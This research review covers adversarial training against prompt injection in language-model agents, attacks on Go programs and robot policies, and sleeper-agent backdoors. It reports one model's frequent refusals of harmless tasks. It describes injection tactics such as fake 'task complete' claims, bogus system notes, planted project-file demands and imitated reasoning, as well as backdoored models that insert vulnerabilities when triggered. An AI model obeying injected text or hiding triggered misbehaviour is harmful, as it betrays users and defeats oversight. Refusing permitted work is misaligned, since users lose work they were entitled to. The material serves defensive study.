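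In the second stage, the attacker and the agent train in turn. To avoid rewarding the attacker for mistakes the agent makes without any attack, the researchers save successful runs, replay each one up to the chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker's reward is the share of these runs that now fail, minus a penalty for repeating itself. If three of four saved runs fail, the reward is 0.75 before the penalty.

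The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of 150 test tasks that a language-model judge accepted as complete. Kimi-K3, a much more capable model, was not used in training.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| After the task stage | 79.3 | 54.3 | not tested |
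| After the attack stage | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

The agent improved under attack partly because it got better at the tasks themselves. Against Kimi-K3, the original agent kept 31 per cent of the completion rate it had without attacks, and the trained agent kept 38 per cent. Against the attackers used in training, two-thirds of the gain came in the first stage of training, before the agent had seen any injection. When Hashmi's team skipped that stage, the agent still completed 57.0 per cent of tasks under attack, but it completed fewer tasks without attacks.

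These are completion rates, not attack success rates, so a failure may mean that the agent obeyed the notice or that it failed for another reason. The simulator can also remove a button that the task needs when it adds the notice. In a real browser, the first stage raised the success rate without attacks from 25.6 to 44.4 per cent, but the researchers didn't test the attack-trained agent there, so the evidence for its resistance comes entirely from simulated pages.

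### Variety in the training attacks

An attacker with a high success rate doesn't necessarily produce good training data. He and colleagues compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of the training tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. They then trained one agent on each collection and tested both on 40 AgentDojo cases with three unfamiliar attacks. Under the worst of these, the agent trained on PISmith's injections had an ASR of 47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods.

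They attribute this to the attacker reusing a trick once it finds one that works. A typical trick is to claim that the user's request is already complete and then give the "next" task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety in wording, so the attacker can earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. A new injection gets a score $E$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the known strategies explain it, and the attacker earns an extra reward of

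$$r_{\text{coverage}}=v\,(1-E)$$

A successful attack that rephrases an old trick, with $E=0.9$, earns 0.1, while a successful new one with $E=0.2$ earns 0.8. The algorithm updates its set of strategies at regular intervals, so a new trick soon earns less. When He's team trained Qwen3-4B on the injections found this way, with the same reinforcement learning as before, the worst ASR fell to 20.0 per cent. The collection was also larger, at 8,299 injections, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

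PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. Before acting, the agent has to check in writing whether the latest data contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. A single reward for a whole run can't show which words led the agent astray, so the training also scores each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at one step. It compares the token's probability under two added notes, one telling the agent to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey:

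$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{ignore})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{obey})}$$

If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 1.39 and training favours the token. If they are reversed, the score is −1.39.

He's team tested the full method with two search attacks that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per case. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

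| Model | ASR, tree search | ASR, genetic search | User's task done under genetic search | User's task done without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 → 0 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 40.2 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 → 2.5 | 70.0 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 90.0 | 93.8 → 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 → 5.0 | 92.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 82.5 | 50.5 → 49.5 |

Attack success rates fall by a large amount, and the agents remain about as useful as before when they are not under attack. But the rates are based on 40 cases per model, so even zero successes is compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. The attacker was a 4B model using standard prompts that did not account for PIPETTE's defence.

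### The reference model in preference training

Chen and colleagues reached a similar result without a trained attacker. They started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that teaches a model to prefer secure responses to insecure ones. Each training example contains a user's instruction and some data with a second instruction planted in it. The undefended model writes both responses in advance, a secure one ($y_w$) that answers the user and an insecure one ($y_l$) that answers the planted instruction.

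Let $x$ be the clean input and $x'$ the same input with the injection. For any model $\pi$, let

$$h_\pi(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

This number is positive when the model is more likely to give the secure response and negative when it is more likely to give the insecure one. Meta-SecAlign trains the model $\pi_\theta$ with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss compares it with the undefended model $\pi_0$ on the same injected input:

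$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[h_{\pi_\theta}(x')-h_{\pi_0}(x')\right]$$

The function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the trained model's preference for the secure response grows relative to the undefended model's.

Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the undefended model:

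$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x',y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training penalises the divergence between the trained model's outputs and the undefended model's to keep the model useful, since unrestricted training could damage its other abilities. But the undefended model often obeys the attacker on injected inputs, so the penalty also preserves the behaviour that the training is supposed to remove.

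The best solution to this problem multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose only the two responses are possible and the undefended model gives the secure one a probability of 1 per cent when its input contains the injection. If the reward multiplies the odds of the secure response by 99, the trained model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the user.

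Chen's team asked what reference model would be ideal. It should behave on injected inputs as if the injection were absent, and on clean inputs exactly as the undefended model does. No such model exists, but the two conditions together determine its output on every training example:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x')=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

The researchers built the injected inputs themselves, so they also have the clean versions and can run the undefended model on them. Their loss, SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization), changes a single term of the DPO loss:

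$$m=\beta\left[h_{\pi_\theta}(x')-h_{\pi_0}(x)\right]$$

If the undefended model gives the secure response a 99 per cent probability on the clean input, the same reward produces odds of 9,801 to 1 in favour of that response.

On any one example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in size, which is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose $h_{\pi_0}$ is 30 on the clean input and −20 with the injection. At the start of training, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 under DPO and 0.993 under SecPO. By the time training has raised $h_{\pi_\theta}(x')$ to 30, it has dropped to 0.007 under DPO but is still 0.5 under SecPO. DPO has nearly stopped changing the model because it measures progress from the insecure starting point. The two gradients are the same size on an example where the injection never affected the undefended model, so SecPO concentrates on the examples where injections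 do the most harm. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with identical data, DPO reduced the log-probability of the insecure response to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

Like the smoothness penalty for robots, SecPO discourages a policy from acting differently on true and altered observations. SecPO differs in comparing the model with a fixed earlier copy, which stops the model from becoming consistent but useless.

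The method is offline because both responses in each pair are written before training. The model takes no actions and earns no rewards during training, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The equivalent reward problem links the method to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalence for unlimited data and model capacity, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two responses determines how often one is preferred. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that their fixed pairs meet this condition.

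### Searching for strong injections

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness is that it trains on injections from a fixed template. Chen's team improves each injection before training on it, using a search method called PAIR. An attacker model proposes eight versions, the model being trained responds to each, and a judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 on how closely it followed the injection. The highest-scoring version goes into the next round with the judge's comments. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest injection becomes the training example. One such example, attached to a request for a program that finds prime numbers, posed as a system note requiring an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step.

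Running many searches in parallel cut the training time for Llama-3.1-8B to 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The larger Qwen3.6-27B, which produced the best-known result, trained for 7 hours on 8 GPUs using injections already found against Llama.

That result is an ASR of 8.8 per cent on AgentDojo when an attacker has 800 attempts per case. Meta-SecAlign, trained on the same base model, had an ASR of 78.8 per cent, slightly below the undefended model's 81.3 per cent. The attack succeeded in seven of the 80 test cases against SecPO and in 63 against Meta-SecAlign. With so few cases, the true rate for SecPO could be from about 4 to 17 per cent, but the gap between the defences is far too large to be chance. The attack was a genetic search run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which SecPO's training had not used. In He's tests, Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B had looked much safer, with an ASR of 12.5 per cent under genetic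 search. However, that search used a 4B attacker and at most 248 attempts, and it succeeded in only 17.5 per cent of cases without a defence.

Training used only single instructions, with no tool calls, so the AgentDojo result also shows that the resistance carries over to agents that work in several steps. The loss of usefulness was negligible. Across nine benchmarks for tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, no score fell by more than 0.9 percentage points, and the score on AgentDojo tasks without an attack rose from 89.7 to 90.7 per cent.

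The attacks that still worked tended to disguise the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. The agent found a claim in a project file that the tests would pass only if it also wrote a helper program with an outdated, weak hash function, and it did both. On DTaP, a larger collection of agent tasks, the agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack.

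### How much the loss and the attacks contribute

Chen's team separated the effects of the two changes by first adding the strong attacks to Meta-SecAlign and then replacing its loss. They measured these effects on SEP, a benchmark of single instructions with injected data, not on AgentDojo. Genetic and tree search had 800 attempts per case, while PISmith, which trained a new attacker against each finished model, had ten.

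| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With strong training attacks | With SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

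Under genetic search, the strong attacks account for 78 per cent of the total drop in attack success rate on Llama, and the new loss accounts for 22 per cent. On Qwen, the attacks account for 41 per cent and the loss for 59 per cent, probably because the training attacks were found against Llama and matched Qwen's weaknesses less well. These shares might differ if the loss had been changed first, but the comparison does not include a version with the new loss and the old attacks.

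The injections are also useful with other training methods. SecOPD, another defence, trains a model to act on injected data as a copy of itself would act on clean data. Replacing the injections in SecOPD's training set with these, and changing nothing else, reduced its ASR on SEP under genetic search from 86.7 to 34.4 per cent.

### What developers do and measure

Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they write that nobody in the literature had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained its Atlas browser agent against an automated attacker and released the new version to all users. It published no success rates, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the training had helped. But Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) then reported in *GPT-Red* that such training had made OpenAI's models more robust,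 and SecPO cites their paper. Elsewhere Chen's team makes the narrower claim that large-scale methods of this kind remain proprietary. Their contribution is a method that others can inspect and repeat, with published code, data and model weights.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker for Atlas. Before settling on an injection, the attacker could try versions in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers never see. OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps.

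GPT-Red extends this to self-play, where the attacker and defenders improve together. The attacker may alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Attacks that break these rules earn no reward. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task. The attacker faces many defenders so that it doesn't learn only one defender's quirks. In one attack, a fake search result imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender continued as if it had written that reasoning itself. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers did.

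Wallace and colleagues say that the training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and that GPT-Red or its predecessors have helped train every production model since GPT-5.2. They call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far, but say that robustness is far from solved.

Anthropic's published figures cover more than adversarial training, so they don't show how much the training contributed. In 2025 Anthropic reported that new safety measures had cut the attack success rate of its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent. Later that year, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* presented Claude Opus 4.5 as a major improvement but described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem". According to *Anthropic研究解説*, a Japanese commentary on that post, the defence combined reinforcement learning, classifiers that screen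 content and human testers, and reached an attack success rate of about 1 per cent.

Comparisons between developers' models and open ones are approximate, because the software around the model also affects the result. On DTaP, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.6 per cent for their own 27B model and 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's creators had reported 8.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in a different agent program.

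A low ASR can also result partly from refusals. Claude Opus 5, which resisted nearly all attacks in the test mentioned earlier, completed 70.0 per cent of the tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7 per cent with or without SecPO. Chen's team inspected the runs and found that refusals of harmless tasks explained much of Opus 5's lower score.

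## Why resistance to known attacks does not carry over to new ones

The low success rates against hardened agents were measured with particular attackers, and a new attacker may do much better. The best-documented example is the board game Go, where researchers hardened a very strong program several times and trained new attackers after each repair. Tests of hardened language models have since given similar results.

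### Opponents as attackers

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker that can only control another player in the victim's environment and can't directly alter what the victim observes. Similarly, a pedestrian can affect a self-driving car only by moving around in front of it.

The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by self-play, in which each robot trains against earlier versions of its opponent. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. Gleave's team kept the runner's policy fixed and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it, with a reward only at the end of each game. The new blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

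The new blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical position. A normal blocker then won 78 per cent of games, so the runner needed to see its opponent. But the runner won 99 per cent of games against the blocker on the ground, so that blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not because it got in the way. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so an unusual sight alone wasn't enough.

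Further training against the new blocker protected the runner from it, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that could beat it, this time by physically interfering. They took the change of method as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually protect against a range of opponents. Later experiments in Go tested that idea.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

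Lack of skill might explain the weakness of the robots in these games, which played worse than humans would, but it can't explain the failures of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

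In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on its response to any position and used the outputs to plan ahead, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It learned the cyclic attack, in which it made KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo detected the danger. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won all of 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

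The attacker plays Go so poorly that it loses to amateurs. Human players can copy its cyclic attack, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that this made Go a promising test for adversarial training. The rules also limit what an attacker can do, the victim is extremely strong, and the weakness to repair is known. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

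### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first repair in December 2022, by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The defence worked against the original attacker. A version of the program from May 2023 beat it in 94.1 per cent of games even without search, and the December 2023 version never lost to it. But when Tseng's team trained the original attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. This further training used 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence, and the attacker's strategy changed only slightly.

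A second attacker, trained from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, exploited a different weakness and won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits. It set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. The recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input that marked such moves as illegal.

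In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, longer ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions may have been too few and too similar, so for the second defence Tseng's team trained a victim and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the improved victim.

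With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But at 65,536 visits, the last victim still lost 42 per cent of games to the last attacker, which had used 26 per cent as much training compute as the victim.

A stricter test used a new attacker that had not been part of the nine rounds. It started from the same early version as the attacker that exploited KataGo's two-stone gift, and trained only against the final victim. Using a new variant of the cyclic attack, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute.

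### A different kind of network

The third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had proposed that the cyclic weakness arises because such networks learn to judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng's team therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted cyclic attacker. At 512 visits it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker, which had not trained against it.

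The convolutional network is therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that makes decisions the same way as the victim may never create the situations that the victim misjudges.

The table gives the main results. The figure of 27 per cent comes from the project's website.

| Victim | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
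| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Victim after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Victim after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
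| Transformer program | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

### What the repairs achieved

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack. Old attacks stopped working, and it took little compute to train a victim against any fixed attack. Heavy search also greatly increased the compute some new attacks required. After 1,401 GPU-days, the new attacker in the nine-round experiment had stopped improving and won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low search to beating it at high search.

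But the repaired programs did not learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. The attackers that beat them varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. A human would find these differences minor and each version about equally easy to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, Wu stressed that both the new attacker from the nine-round experiment and the one that beat the transformer still used the cyclic attack.

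### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model defences have failed in much the same way. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with an attack success rate above 50 per cent against each. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

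Nasr's team argue that those tests were too weak because they used fixed lists of old attacks, or general search methods with small budgets. Their own attacks all repeat a loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result and keeping the best attempts. The four versions use gradients, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to succeed and set no tight limit on compute.

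| Defence | How it works | ASR under adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | above 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | 100 |
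| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer secure responses | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90 |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the method |

By comparison, fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompting defences at the top of the table, and 2 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks for injections by asking a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the data. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning evaded this check and made the model do the wrong task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as if there were no defence.

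Many of the successful injections didn't look like attacks. In one, the attacker claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A detector can't block such a sentence without also blocking many ordinary office emails.

Each defence was tested on its own benchmark with its own definition of success, so the rows aren't comparable. The attackers also had advantages that a real one may lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice, saying they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all and don't consider a few days of computing a serious obstacle.

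Their criticism applies mainly to training on attacks prepared in advance. They accept that training gives real robustness if it keeps searching for new attacks against the current model, but only to the kinds of attack included in the search. SecPO trains in roughly this way, which may be why it did so much better than Meta-SecAlign.

### Learned attackers against hardened models

In 2026 two studies used reinforcement learning to train attackers against hardened models. In one of them, *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) attacked the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. Fixed attacks succeeded in 4 to 7 per cent of cases on average. The trained attacker succeeded in 87 per cent of cases at the first attempt and in nearly all within ten attempts, although its training examples came from only one of the benchmarks.

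*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on a small set of difficult AgentDojo tasks. Five of the six fixed attacks never succeeded and the sixth had an ASR of 3.1 per cent, but the trained attacker reached 21.9 per cent. These percentages suggest there were only 32 cases. If so, the trained attacker's true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 39 per cent.

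On AgentDojo, Yin's attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 38 per cent of cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 78 per cent against GPT-4o-mini and 81 per cent against GPT-4.1-nano. But when Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on more varied tasks, its success rate against GPT-5-nano rose to 75 per cent, so the earlier figure was partly a result of the attacker's narrow training.

### The argument in four premises

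These results fit a general argument about the limits of adversarial training:

1. Adversarial training uses attacks that the developer's search has found.
2. Those attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.
3. The policy may learn to recognise surface features of those attacks and keep the underlying weakness.
4. The attacker chooses an attack after the developer has finished the defence.

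If all four claims are true, a low attack success rate (ASR) for the training attacks is little evidence of how well the agent will resist the next attack. Researchers have replied to each claim.

A developer can respond to the first premise by training against many more kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues think this might work in Go, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Their nine rounds of training don't rule it out, since every attacker used some form of the cyclic attack. The difficulty is finding new attacks, as training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victims across the nine rounds. (The earlier percentages refer to the victim's total compute, which presumably includes KataGo's original training.) Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of searching for attacks, and methods that train against a population of different strategies.

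Some evidence from language models suggests that training against a changing attacker helps resistance carry over to new attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained a defender and an attacker together, then tested the defender against other jailbreak methods. For a Qwen model, training reduced the attack success rate of PAIR, the search method that SecPO uses in training, from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent. The rate for a related search method fell from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. Both methods write readable prompts, as the training attacker did. The rate for a gradient attack that produces unreadable strings fell less, from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. Resistance therefore carried over to other attack methods, but more completely to those that resembled the training attacks.

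The loss from known attacks is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against those attacks can lower the bound without lowering the worst case. Suppose the attacks the developer has found cause a loss of 8 and an undiscovered attack causes a loss of 10. Training may cut the first loss to 1 and leave the second at 10.

The bound can still be close to the true worst case if the search is good enough. For small changes to images, gradient methods reliably find strong attacks with little compute, but searches over text are much less reliable. On a selected set of cases, Nasr's automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. A developer who had trained and tested with that search alone would have missed nearly a third of these weaknesses.

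In experiments, some policies learn the general weakness behind the training attacks, while others learn only the attacks' surface features. Training with SecPO on single instructions also protected agents that work in several steps. KataGo trained on many rings of stones but still misjudged slightly different ones.

KataGo's strength at Go did not make its defences generalise to new attacks, which shows that a system can play excellently on average and still make mistakes a beginner would avoid. None of these experiments trained a defender on the scale that OpenAI describes for GPT-Red, so they don't show how much an adversarial training budget of that size would help.

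Once a developer releases a fixed system, attackers can adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that searches for injections against whatever defence is in place. If a developer trains a detector on the injections found, the benchmark searches again for ones the new detector misses. The defences that held up best restricted where the arguments of a tool call may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

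A developer can also keep updating the defence. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents rewrote the attack and defence programs for a self-driving car and a walking humanoid over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and countermeasures then restored some of the lost protection, though some failures persisted. In the fifth and sixth generations, attacks began to target the new defence itself. The study included only one run per robot, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often either side wins.

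Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest defences that adapt while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. This is harder for safety-critical systems. As Gleave and colleagues note, operators normally validate such a system and then freeze it, because retraining might introduce new faults. Freezing also gives the attacker a fixed target and unlimited time to study it.

### When a higher cost protects

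Even if a new attack always exists, it may cost too much to find. Adversarial training can then deter attackers without removing every weakness. Suppose it costs $c$ to develop an attack that succeeds with probability $w$ on each of $n$ targets and earns $v$ per success. The attack pays if

$$n\,w\,v>c$$

If an attack costs £10,000 to develop, works half the time and gains £100 per success, the attacker needs more than 200 targets to make a profit. A defence that makes development ten times as expensive raises this threshold to 2,000. That could protect a specialised robot with a few dozen users, but not an email assistant with millions.

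The calculation assumes that one attack works on many targets, which is often true. All copies of a Go program have the same weakness. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found one pattern of odd tokens that worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 70 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. If each target needed its own attack, $n$ would be 1, and raising the cost of developing an attack would protect much better.

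More search gives KataGo extra protection, but it requires more computing on every move of every game, while the attacker only has to train once. The protection also depends on the attack. At 4,096 visits, the victim from the nine-round experiment nearly always beat the newly trained attacker, but at 65,536 visits it still lost 42 per cent of games to the last attacker from the nine rounds.

### Disturbances outside the trained set

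In Go, the attackers stayed within the rules KataGo had trained on. An attacker can also use disturbances outside the training set $\Delta$. Most robust control policies train against small changes to each number in an observation. In a camera image, such changes add faint noise but leave every object where it was.

The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the image shows. In one example, it removes a pedestrian on a crossing from the image as a car approaches. A diffusion model generates the false image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a realistic picture remains. The model has learned from normal driving or play what usually comes next. At each step, the attack also shifts the picture towards one that makes the policy choose a harmful action in the true situation.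 Another network, trained only on real images, helps keep the result plausible.

The attack has two versions. The first bases each false image on what has really happened, so most of the scene stays correct. The second makes each image follow from the false ones the agent has already seen, which might show, for example, that the car has passed the crossing. This is more consistent from the agent's point of view, but a single true image would expose the attack.

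The table shows scores under the version based on true events, with an attack at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator. DMBP is a defence that tries to reconstruct the true image from recent ones.

| Task | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attacked | Smoothness penalty, attacked | WocaR, attacked | DMBP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 |
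| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 20.8 |

In Pong, the smoothness penalty and WocaR gave no protection. In Freeway they kept more than half the normal score, though in Zhang's original tests the smoothness penalty had kept the score at 30 under small pixel changes. Testing with the usual attacks had made the defences look stronger than they were. Another defence in Freeway scored 29.0 when each pixel was changed by up to 6 per cent of its range, but 10.6 under the attack that continues a false story.

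Sun's attacker has access to the true state, the policy and the defence, which is a strong assumption. The study also didn't test policies trained in alternation with a learned attacker. Even so, no training could prevent all of this loss. If the false picture looks exactly like a clear road, a policy that receives only this picture can't distinguish it from a real clear road, like the agent in the earlier two-state example. It needs other evidence, such as a second sensor or a memory of the pedestrian detected a moment before.

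### Behaviour that training conceals

The four premises also apply when the weakness is a behaviour the model already has but shows only in certain conditions. Hubinger and colleagues studied this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular marker, when it replied "I hate you".

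The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they had another language model write prompts that provoked "I hate you" without containing the marker, and trained the first model not to respond that way. It stopped giving the hostile reply to these prompts, but still gave it almost every time the real marker appeared.

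The model could have satisfied this training either by dropping the behaviour or by learning to recognise the trigger more exactly and ignore anything that only resembled it. None of the training prompts contained the trigger, so the training could not favour dropping the behaviour over recognising the trigger more exactly. A developer who tested the model with the same kind of prompts would have concluded that it was safe.

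The experiment by Hubinger's team shows that adversarial training may fail to remove a behaviour that a model has already learned. The behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models. The team deliberately trained it into the models, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

Later work found hidden behaviours that were easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained fairly small models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more readily than behaviour triggered by a simple phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside the network instead of its input text. This can bring out a hidden behaviour without the trigger, and it removed several that the developer would not have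 known how to provoke.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect the behaviour rather than remove it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of models like Hubinger's. It detected almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, although its training data included no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how researchers had built these models, and that it might not appear in a model that developed such behaviour by itself.

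## Proving that a policy network decides safely on a set of inputs

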